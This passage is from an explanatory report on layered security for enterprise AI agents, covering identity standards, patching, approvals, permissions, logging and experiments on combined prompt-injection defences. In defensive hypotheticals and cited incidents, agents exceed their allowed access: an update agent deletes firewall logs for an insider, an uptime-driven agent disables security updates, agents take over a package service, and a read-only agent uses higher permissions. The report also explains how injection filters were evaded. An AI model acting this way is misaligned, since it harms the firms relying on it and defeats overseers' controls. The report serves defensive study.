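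Two products can follow the same standard and still not work together, because standards leave room for choices. The draft profile by Tulshibagwale and Deshpande is supposed to prevent this by setting minimum requirements. It covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, and a product needs to support only one of these to qualify. It does not cover changes in risk level, so a product could meet the full profile without being able to handle the signal in step 4.

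The profile is also unfinished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on 15 September to revise the profile and restart the reviews. The new reviews take 75 days and the vote normally takes another 14, so even an immediate restart would have delayed approval until mid-December.

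Okta sells more of the design than it did in March, but mostly the parts that find agents and manage their access. Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026) gives the status of its features up to July, and later announcements fill in the rest:

| Integration or feature | Status |
|---|---|
| SSF and CAEP messages between different companies' products | Demonstrated in October 2025, but not with AI agents |
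| Importing agents into Okta from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow platforms | On sale |
| Controlling and logging connections between agents | On sale since July 2026 |
| Agent SSO, Okta's product based on Cross App Access | On sale |
| CrowdStrike software that finds agents on employees' computers and reports them to Okta | Beta test since June 2026 |
| Okta's Agent Gateway | Trial by request in July 2026; launched by September |
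| Revoking active tokens and sessions at Okta's gateway | Planned as of September 2026 |
| Intent-based authorization | Planned for 2027 |

The CrowdStrike integration clearly illustrates the alliance's idea, since one member's product finds an agent and another's adds it to the firm's records. This helps the firm discover agents but does not stop an attack in progress.

Agent SSO comes at no extra cost to Okta customers, according to Thiemann in *Oktane '26 brings clarity to AI agent identity security*. クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026) reports that Okta announced support on 10 November for other identity providers compatible with Cross App Access, including Ping, Descope and Oracle. Firms that use one of these providers can therefore add Okta's agent controls without replacing the system their employees use to log in.

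The most important missing feature for the accounts agent is the ability to end an active session. In September, Okta could deactivate a suspicious agent to block new sessions, but it was still planning to add a way to revoke active tokens and sessions at the gateway. If an agent already had a 60-minute token for a system that checked only the expiry time, deactivating the agent might not stop it until the token expired. A buyer should ask the vendor to deactivate an agent halfway through a task and see whether its next tool call succeeds.

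The alliance plans cross-vendor tests based on existing open standards, according to THE Journal's *New Industry Alliance to Work Toward Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026). The alliance launched in September without any results. Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, notes that it does not prescribe particular technologies, and thinks doing so would have destroyed the collaboration because members have competing interests. A firm can therefore use the design to see which roles it needs to fill, but not which combinations of products will work together.

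## Where do the layers conflict or leave gaps?

Even when a firm installs every layer, one can make another harder to run. An urgent patch may stop the payment system, and a log detailed enough for investigating an agent also records what staff asked it to do. Other problems go unsolved because each layer's designers expect another layer to handle them.

### Fast patching and stable service

On 11 November 2026, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later, a network malfunction at the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. By 17 November, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had also suffered outages.

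In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI agents were not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

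Only the NSA's outage was officially attributed to security patching. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after the patching that followed. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

Some experts suspect that the surge in patches is contributing to outages more widely. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours, without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. This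 could plausibly cause outages, but it does not fit Microsoft's case well, because the faulty fix was months old and Microsoft has not said what it was for.

Delaying patches is also risky. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, writes that as Chicago's chief information officer he used to let patches "bake in" while other organisations discovered whether they broke anything. He argues that firms can no longer safely wait, because attackers were using the PHP flaws within days. He would spend as much on stability and security as on new AI features, and have a person who understands the system approve every change to it.

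Another remedy is to rush only the patches that matter most. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. A firm cannot predict exactly which flaws attackers will choose, but it can start by patching those already under attack.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) favours fast patching by default. In its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse warns that AI is exposing decades of "technical debt", the problems that organisations built up by putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products. The NCSC had already advised firms to install updates as soon as possible, ideally automatically. The newsletter Resilient Cyber noted that some organisations would hesitate because automatic updates can disrupt service and leave little time for testing.

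The centre's answer is to test updates and release them in phases. An accounts department could update one clerk's computer in the morning, check that invoices still go through, and update the others that evening. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the centre advises that the business, rather than the security team, should be responsible for the risk of not updating. The decision then rests with someone accountable for disruptions such as late wages as well as for break-ins.

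Lionel Litty of Menlo Security said in Computer Weekly that firms also need containment, which limits the harm an attacker can do through a flaw. Good containment gives a firm more time to test a patch.

### Human approval and automation

Goldstein's final approval needs a person with the time and attention to give it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checkpoints at which someone can approve a step, redirect the agent or take over. But the Forum considers reviewing every output impractical when many agents work in parallel and influence one another. It also regards how much friction the checkpoints should add as an open question, since tired users may approve requests without reading them.

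An agent that refers only a small share of its actions to a person can still generate many approval requests. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a system that let agents proceed on their own 79.5% of the time, blocked them 14.4% of the time and asked a person the remaining 6.1%. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would generate 61 requests.

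To save people's attention for the actions that need it most, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise firms to classify actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is and whether anyone could reverse it. They say the system's designers or operators should then decide which actions need human approval, and should never leave that choice to the agent.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. An accounts agent might need another agent's agreement to send a supplier an unusual reply, and a clerk's approval as well to propose a large payment. This reduces the number of requests people receive, but the agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents and the methods they use to reach agreement. Approval by other agents is therefore weaker protection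 than approval by an attentive person.

The agencies also recommend live monitoring that can interrupt a task, and ways to reverse its results afterwards. A clerk might reasonably let an agent change an invoice's category without approval if the system can undo the change, but not send a payment to a stranger.

### Least privilege and useful agents

Narrow permissions mean fewer approvals, because the agent can do less harm, but they also make the agent less useful. The Forum suggests that a firm could protect an email agent from prompt injection by accepting messages only from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox the agent can open, or letting it write only to approved recipients. An accounts agent limited to trusted senders could not read an enquiry from a new supplier, and one limited to approved recipients could not answer it.

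Firms can also make this trade-off in the other direction. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation gives its agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews that access only at deployment. In another of their scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission checks made when it started. An attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can then use it to manage customers' accounts, and eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

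Developers have tried giving an agent each permission only when a task needs it and removing it immediately afterwards, which the Forum calls adaptive least privilege. This suits a single payment, but the Forum points out that much of an agent's value lies in recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. The agent saves its user less work if it has to obtain new permission each time.

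As a compromise, the agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions at the moment of use. The accounts agent could then keep standing permission to read invoices but would need new permission for every payment proposal. The agencies also advise firms to start with restricted access, widen it as tests show the agent behaves well, and reduce it again after failures. Firms would still have to decide how much evidence justifies each increase.

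### Detailed logs and privacy

A firm deciding whether to give an agent wider access needs records of what the agent has done. The agencies want firms to monitor users' prompts and the agent's tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning and decisions. These records help investigators, but they reveal a lot about the people who use the agent. The Forum lists monitoring that preserves privacy as an open research problem, and expects it to become harder as agents run longer tasks with more sub-agents.

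The agencies also warn that systems of agents attract thieves because they bring together prompts, company documents and secret keys. A bigger log does not necessarily make an agent easier to understand, because long chains of reasoning produce repetitive, poorly organised records.

The remedies so far are partial. The agencies recommend logging methods that save storage without losing critical information. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who can read them, which would protect staff while preserving the evidence. For example, an accounts department could let managers see payment totals but show a clerk's exact requests only to someone investigating an incident.

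### Security agents with powerful access

Firms increasingly have AI agents read these logs, look for attacks and repair software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says agentic AI could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". But it warns that the combination of autonomy, tools and powerful access creates openings for prompt injection and for agents to gain more access than they should have.

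Security work makes it hard to keep hostile text away from agents with broad permissions. An agent that installs patches needs permission to change many machines, and one that investigates phishing has to read messages that attackers wrote. If one agent does both jobs, it reads those messages while having the power to alter the firm's computers.

The six agencies describe a hypothetical update agent that can write to almost any file on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is not in the IT group that is supposed to have such powers. The agent's own permissions allowed it to delete the logs, so the insider didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

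In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. A single agent thus settles the conflict between patching and stable service by making the system less secure.

The agencies' recommended controls would stop the insider by checking the requester's permissions, holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and keeping the logs where agents cannot write to them. For the uptime problem, the agencies recommend testing agents against security limits as well as performance goals.

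They also advise firms to use separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. One agent could read suspicious emails and recommend a response, while another, which never reads email, installs patches. The first agent's recommendation still reaches the second, so the firm needs rules for how far the second agent may act on it.

### What injection research leaves to access control

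Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, argues that prompt-injection researchers tend to leave such rules to others, implicitly assuming that ordinary access control will handle the rest once agents can resist hostile text. Tallam disagrees with that assumption and points to SQL injection. Parameterised queries solved that problem, but web applications still needed good systems for logins and permissions.

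Tallam calls the remaining problem "authorization propagation", which means keeping permissions correct throughout a job as agents fetch data, delegate tasks and combine results. This can fail without an attacker. Even an agent with correct permissions can misuse them if it follows instructions in a hostile email.

Ordinary access control checks whether a person or agent *s* may use resource *r* at time *t*, which Tallam writes as auth(*s*, *r*, *t*). A system can run this check on each source *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ⱼ that an agent reads. But the agent then combines the sources into a new result, *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ⱼ), and permission to read each source does not determine whether the user may see the result. Because *f* is a language model, nobody has an exact description of what it will reveal.

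Tallam cites a study in which attacks split a request into parts that each looked harmless but together broke the firm's policy. The attacks succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, but suggests that firms restrict which sources an agent may combine and record which sources contributed to each result for later checking.

Permissions can also change while an agent is working. Tallam compares three times at which a system could check them:

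| When the system checks | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the job | Simple | The agent may keep using data that the firm has since restricted |
| Each time the agent opens data | Uses current permissions | The job may stop halfway |
| Before the user receives the result | Keeps the result from someone who may not see it | The agent may have done the work for nothing |

Time limits on permissions work poorly for fast agents, which can make hundreds of calls before a 60-minute token expires. Tallam cites research by Parakhin on limiting permissions by number of actions instead. If the system rechecks permission after every *n* calls, the agent can make at most *n* unauthorised ones, however fast it works.

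Several research groups have built parts of a solution, including tokens that record each delegation and software that tracks how one agent's output affects another's actions. Tallam lists seven requirements for a complete system and finds no existing framework that meets them all. It is still unclear whether firms can combine the parts without causing new failures.

### Authority along a chain of agents

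In Tallam's example, a financial analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. A coordinating agent divides up the work, a second agent fetches documents and a third writes the summary. If every agent inherits the analyst's full authority, each has more access than it needs, but if each has only its own permissions, they may not be able to finish the job.

The Blueprint Alliance's limit on sub-agents' permissions stops authority from growing as it passes down a chain of agents, but today's tools cannot reliably trace that authority through a long chain.

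In the example, the second agent cannot open a restricted workspace that contains a memo about a liability that could change the valuation. The third agent could still write a summary from the other documents, and the analyst might be allowed to read it. But the summary would be misleading if it appeared complete. The system therefore has to tell the analyst that it left out a source, as well as enforce permissions correctly.

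Trust between agents can spread further than anyone intended. The agencies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first and any agents that rely on it. Agents may also create sub-agents that their operators cannot see. The agencies would forbid agents from changing their own permissions and require every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

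Tallam also reports failures from a real business AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, a gateway was supposed to limit a user's session to a particular workspace. When it could not set up that limit, it let the session continue with wider access. In another, the system reported that a user had entered a workspace even though it had failed to apply the workspace's restrictions, so the user wrongly believed that the workspace was isolated.

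The engineers fixed both problems by making the system "fail closed", so it refuses access when it cannot apply the intended limits. Tallam acknowledges that a few cases from one platform do not prove the whole theory, and that some systems cannot stop every time a permission check fails. For those, Tallam recommends planning a reduced service, with clear rules about who is accountable for it. The accounts agent might, for example, keep answering questions about paid invoices but stop proposing payments.

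### Agents outside the register

All these controls are harder to apply to an agent the firm does not know about. The Blueprint Alliance's design exempts some agents from registration, such as assistants on employees' laptops. The six agencies are stricter, advising firms to compare the register regularly with the agents that are running and to refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key not on the register.

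The accounting system can refuse unlisted agents only if it can recognise them. As NIST warned, an agent running under an employee's account can impersonate that employee, so its requests may look like the employee's own. The agencies' recommendation that every agent have its own keys would help, provided staff stop sharing their logins.

A name in the register can also point to the wrong program. On the platform Tallam studied, add-on agents could present valid credentials even though nobody had verified the software packages they ran from. The engineers fixed this by building the packages from verified components. The agencies warn of a similar problem outside the firm, where attackers publish malicious agents and tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. The agencies recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code.

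### Responsibility divided among vendors

The accounts agent may depend on a model from one company, a harness from another and an MCP server from a third. The Forum divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, organisations that deploy agents, providers of tools and harnesses, outside services that agents contact, and users. Each group controls only some of the layers, so the Forum wants security guidance for each group that covers the parts it can change.

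It can still be unclear who is accountable for a failure. In one of the agencies' scenarios, several agents work together to approve payments and make an error. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to find which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, and written policies that define legal accountability and name who owns the risk. These measures help a firm that runs agents more than they help outsiders harmed by those agents, such as Hugging Face.

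A firm may also know little about how well its vendors handle security. Goldstein argues that a vendor's security certificate is little evidence that its code would withstand examination by an AI model. Computer Weekly reports that Whitehouse advises larger organisations to seek assurance from both commercial and open-source suppliers that they are ready for the wave of patches.

Vendors can help by publishing the gaps in their own products. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* is a self-assessment of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks agents' messages, tool calls and communication with one another. Microsoft lists 11 risks, one more than the OWASP list described earlier, and rates the toolkit's coverage as full for eight and partial for three:

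| Risk with partial coverage | What the toolkit does | What is missing | Microsoft's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed or malicious components | Allows only approved tools | A list of software components and a scan for their known flaws | Add a scanner such as GitHub's Dependabot |
| Poisoned memory | Detects tampering with saved records | Isolation and integrity checks for the agent's memory | Add a program that checks snapshots of the memory |
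| People trusting agents too much | Keeps a log that reviewers can check | A built-in step for human approval | Add one for high-risk actions |

A buyer can use this table to see what else the firm needs, but the "full" ratings are less informative. "Full" seems to mean that the toolkit has a control for the risk, not that the control always works. For hostile text that changes an agent's goal, the rating rests on a filter that checks incoming messages against a list of blocked patterns. Such filters can miss attacks that adapt to them, and Microsoft reports that outside researchers worked out its blocked patterns from the source code. It now advises developers to keep these patterns in separate configuration files.

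Microsoft also traced two incidents to unfinished code that was supposed to verify trust but approved every request. The toolkit now flags such code as a critical problem. Microsoft says its assessment is not an audit and tells organisations to do their own audits with qualified auditors.

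## Is there evidence that layered protection works?

Experiments in 2026 show that a second control can stop attacks that the first one misses, especially if the two work in different ways. They also show that extra layers sometimes add little protection and can keep an agent from doing its job. The experiments tested small groups of controls, mostly against prompt injection. No independent party appears to have published a test of a whole blueprint.

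### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an accounts department receives 1,000 hostile emails, and each of its three controls misses 10% of them. If the controls fail independently, the chance that all three miss a particular email is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so about one email gets through. If all three miss the same emails, 100 get through, and the second and third controls add nothing.

The real number may be somewhere in between. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 emails are disguised well enough to defeat every control, and each control also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the others. Each control still misses 10% overall, but about 50 emails get past all three, which is 50 times as many as multiplying the three miss rates would give.

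A firm cannot distinguish these cases by testing each control separately, because every test gives the same 10%. It has to run the same attacks against all the controls and count how many get past every one.

Controls that share a component can also fail together, as OpenAI's sandbox and network limits did when its agents took over the package service.

Adding layers increases false alarms, because any one layer can stop a payment. If three layers each independently block 5% of legitimate payments, together they block about 14%.

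### Do rules and AI judges miss the same actions?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly tested the independence of five controls, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. The other four were "judges", language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

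| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both, if independent | Got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here, *P* is the share of actions that get past all the controls, and *g* is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. Two independent controls score 2. The two judges in the table together score about 1.3, while the rules and the judge combined score about 2.1. Even all four judges together scored below 2.

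Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. A firm that uses one language model to check another should therefore not count them as two full layers, even if they come from different vendors.

A control's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much it adds to other controls. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

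Fixed rules work only where someone has written suitable ones. On a separate collection of actions, mostly involving cloud services and software infrastructure, the original rules missed 53%. Yang's tests also did not include an attacker who adapted to the controls, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang found no sign that the rules and judges failed together, but does not consider it established that they fail independently.

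The results also depended on what happens after a control refers an action to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Yang found that it missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals counted as successes and 9.8% if they counted as failures. The study had no human reviewers, so the lower figure applies only to a firm whose staff would catch the referred actions.

### Adding layers one at a time

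In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of layered defences as well as the protection they provide. They tested an agent with no defences and with 65 arrangements of one to four defences, drawn from a set of 13 designed to counter prompt injection. Each version of the agent attempted the same 40 ordinary tasks and faced 240 attacks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging systems. The undefended agent completed 80% of the ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of the attacks on it succeeded.

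The researchers then tailored new attacks to three of the arrangements, and ran those attacks against the undefended agent for comparison:

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Same tailored attacks with no defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks around outside text; a restricted set of tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| Checks on tool calls; removal of command-like text | 50.0% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
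| Four layers: marks, two text cleaners and checks on tool calls | 5.0% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

The arrangement in the top row is good evidence for layering. With both defences, the agent completed 75.0% of its users' tasks while under attack, compared with 48.3% with the marks alone and 52.9% with the tool restriction alone. The four-layer version stopped every fixed attack, but the agent could then do almost none of its work. Against tailored attacks, the four-layer version did no better than the two-layer version.

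Chen and colleagues' results support Yang's finding that different kinds of control work better together. When they paired a defence that changes or filters text with one that restricts tools or checks actions, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, compared with 7.1% for pairs that only changed or filtered text.

The researchers also examined the 38 ordinary tasks that the four-layer agent failed. They attributed 30 of the failures to interactions between defences and six to a single defence, while the cause of the other two was unclear. In one combination, a defence added marker characters to a file's identification number, so the next tool could not find the file. In an accounts department, the same fault might corrupt an invoice number.

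Some of these faults can be repaired. After the researchers preserved information about where cleaned text had come from, the four-layer agent completed 35% of ordinary tasks, up from 5%, and still resisted every fixed attack. They also turned their repairs into rules for an AI coding agent, which repaired six combinations that had not been used to develop the rules. Those combinations then completed 100% of ordinary tasks, up from 85.4%.

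Layered defences add less protection when the underlying model is stronger. Most of these tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. When the researchers switched to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 0.8% of fixed attacks succeeded without any defences, and the best two-layer arrangement reduced the share of tasks completed by 15 percentage points. A firm should therefore repeat such tests when it changes models, because a layer that was worth using before may no longer be.

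Among the smaller experiments in 2026, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested four defences for groups of agents, singly and together: signed messages, cleaning of text that passes between agents, narrow permissions and detection of unusual behaviour. Using all four reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 31.2% to 4.2% and increased running time by 4.7%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded took forms that the text-cleaning layer did not recognise.

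*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) isolated the effect of labels on untrusted content. In one test, an agent refused every attack until the researchers added a record of a successful attack to its memory, after which 35% of attacks succeeded. Putting a warning label on that memory reduced the figure to zero. The researchers chose a combination of model and attack that would make the labels' effect easy to see, so other agents may benefit less.

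*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compared four versions of a system: one with no defences, two with one family of defences each, and one with both families. The last version also had two extra controls, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining the two families.

Combining defences can also break one of them without anyone noticing. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' memory, layering four defences cut off the part that ranks stored information, and the combined setup failed on every question. The researchers noticed the fault because it caused a crash, and fixed it before the runs they reported. They warned that a fault that didn't cause a crash might have been mistaken for a valid result.

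### A healthcare deployment

Laboratory tests do not show whether a firm can keep several layers running in practice. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company, where a leak of patient records could break US privacy law. Maiti is vice president of trust at the healthcare technology company Commure and founded a security company, so this is an insider's account.

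The design has four layers. The first three are a sandbox, a credential proxy and a list of permitted network destinations for each type of agent. The fourth, which Maiti calls prompt integrity, attaches a trusted record of the sender to every message, labels outside text as untrusted and gives the model standing rules not to obey it.

Maiti considers the prompt layer the "most brittle" because it relies on the model to follow instructions about how to treat its input. The other three layers don't rely on the model in this way, so they should still protect the keys and limit where data can go even if the model obeys a hostile message. This reasoning is sound, but the paper gives no attack success rates to show how well the layers work together.

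Maiti did measure the state of the machines. On 11 March, an AI agent that audits the others found four serious problems on three of the nine machines, including 12 credentials in one agent's settings file. It fixed all four that day, but some less serious problems remained open. This is evidence for regular audits rather than for the four-layer design.

The full design may not have been running. The paper's summary describes it as deployed, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". The newest machine setup, dated 9 March, lacked the sandbox, the credential proxy and a list of permitted destinations for each agent. All nine agents did use the standing rules in the prompt layer, so the clearest evidence of deployment covers only part of the layer that Maiti trusts least. The paper also refers to a 90-day deployment, but the events it dates span only 36 days.

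Maiti compared the design with 11 case studies from an earlier study of similar agents and counted nine as directly covered. One of the nine describes agents usefully helping each other, which required no defence. For the other eight, the comparison matches problems to controls on paper.

*Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) uses a similar method to validate its security framework, MAAIS. The framework's seven layers cover infrastructure, data, models, agent execution, accountability, user access and monitoring. Arora and Hastings matched these layers to 12 attacker tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and found at least one relevant layer for each tactic. They call this a "preliminary exercise". It can reveal a missing layer, but not a serious flaw within a layer, such as an insecure sandbox.

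### Where research on defences is thin

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of seven layers and four timescales. The layers range from the model and its memory to outside suppliers and governance, and the timescales from attacks that work immediately to hidden flaws that stay dormant and behaviour that drifts slowly.

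Defences cluster where attacks are already well studied, mainly fast attacks on models, memory and tools. Seven of the grid's 28 cells contain no defences, and Chu reports documented attacks in three of those seven. The true number may be higher than three, because another of the seven cells, which covers dormant flaws in the model itself, contains six papers, including work on hidden backdoors.

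Research is thinnest on slow attacks that involve groups of agents, suppliers or governance. Only 9 of the 144 paper placements in the grid cover these attacks (some papers appear in more than one cell), although Chu considers them the most severe. None of the ten agent security benchmarks in the survey covers attacks that develop across sessions or lie dormant. A test that ends after one task would miss, for example, a forged invoice that leaves a false note in the accounts agent's memory in March and affects a payment in June.

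The map shows what researchers claim their defences cover, not how well those defences work. Chu sorted the papers alone, and the search left out most vendor advisories and conference talks, so commercial products may cover some of the gaps in the map.

Chu also offers a proof that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the defence reads only its own layer and that the attack leaves no trace there, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. It also covers only detecting or blocking an attack, and a control can reduce the damage without doing either. For example, a payment limit caps the loss from a hostile email without detecting it.

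### Surveys of agent incidents

Vendors often use surveys to argue that firms need these layers. The 88% incident figure in Okta's March announcement matches one published by Gravitee (2026). Gravitee sells software for managing agents and paid for the research behind its figure. Its chief executive told CSO Online, in *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), that the study began with the hypothesis that businesses had not caught up with agent governance, and that the research "validates that".

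Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) describes the survey, which Opinion Matters conducted in December 2025 among 750 technology executives and managers (500 in the United States and 250 in Britain) at organisations with at least 250 employees. However, Claw Times and nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* both give 919 respondents for Gravitee's report, so it is unclear which sample the 88% describes.

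The survey question was whether the organisation had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to AI agents in the past 12 months, so unproven suspicions counted as well as confirmed incidents. Gravitee's examples include deleted databases and exposed confidential data, but also agents that acted on outdated information, which many firms would call an ordinary error. One respondent quoted by nocode.tech had found a supposedly read-only agent making requests with higher permissions. This is a control failure, but the quotation does not mention any harm.

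The percentage is also a share of organisations, not agents. According to CSO Online, the average organisation in the survey had 36.9 agents. If each agent had an independent 5.6% chance of causing a confirmed or suspected incident in a year, 88% of organisations of that size would report at least one. The headline figure is therefore compatible with about 17 out of 18 agents causing no reported incidents that year.

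Accounts of the survey also differ on the share of agents that were not actively monitored or secured. Gravitee reported 47%, while CSO Online reported 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have confused the monitored share with the unmonitored one.

Other surveys found lower incident rates. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, reported in April that 65% of respondents had experienced agent-related incidents in the past year. In another of its surveys, of 445 IT and security professionals, nearly half of organisations had experienced one. The Alliance disclosed that Zenity, an agent security company, paid for that survey and helped write the questions.

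Some surveys measure demand for security rather than the danger that agents pose. Okta's *Survey* (2026) reports that 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Okta commissioned the survey a few months before it began selling its own agent security product.

These surveys make it plausible that many firms have had trouble with agents. They are weak evidence that any particular blueprint works, because they do not compare incidents at firms that use layered controls with incidents at similar firms that don't.

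### The missing independent test

In March, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large, long-term studies had yet compared incident rates under different security frameworks (*AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*). Koyejo considered the field "too nascent" for such a controlled comparison. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, an AI security company, and so has little commercial reason to understate the evidence for security controls.

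The Blueprint Alliance plans to test whether its members' products work together. Those tests are necessary, but they would not show that the whole design stops attacks. An independent evaluation would need to cover all four dangers, including stolen credentials and unpatched software, and let attackers adapt to the defences. It would also need to remove each layer in turn and count both the attacks that succeed and the tasks the agents complete.

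A firm can run a small version of this test. The accounts department could give a test copy of its agent last month's invoices and a set of simulated hostile emails, then repeat the test with a different control switched off each time. If removing a control lets no more attacks through and the agent processes more invoices correctly, the firm should find out why before keeping that control. The control may be redundant, or the test may not include the attacks it is meant to stop.
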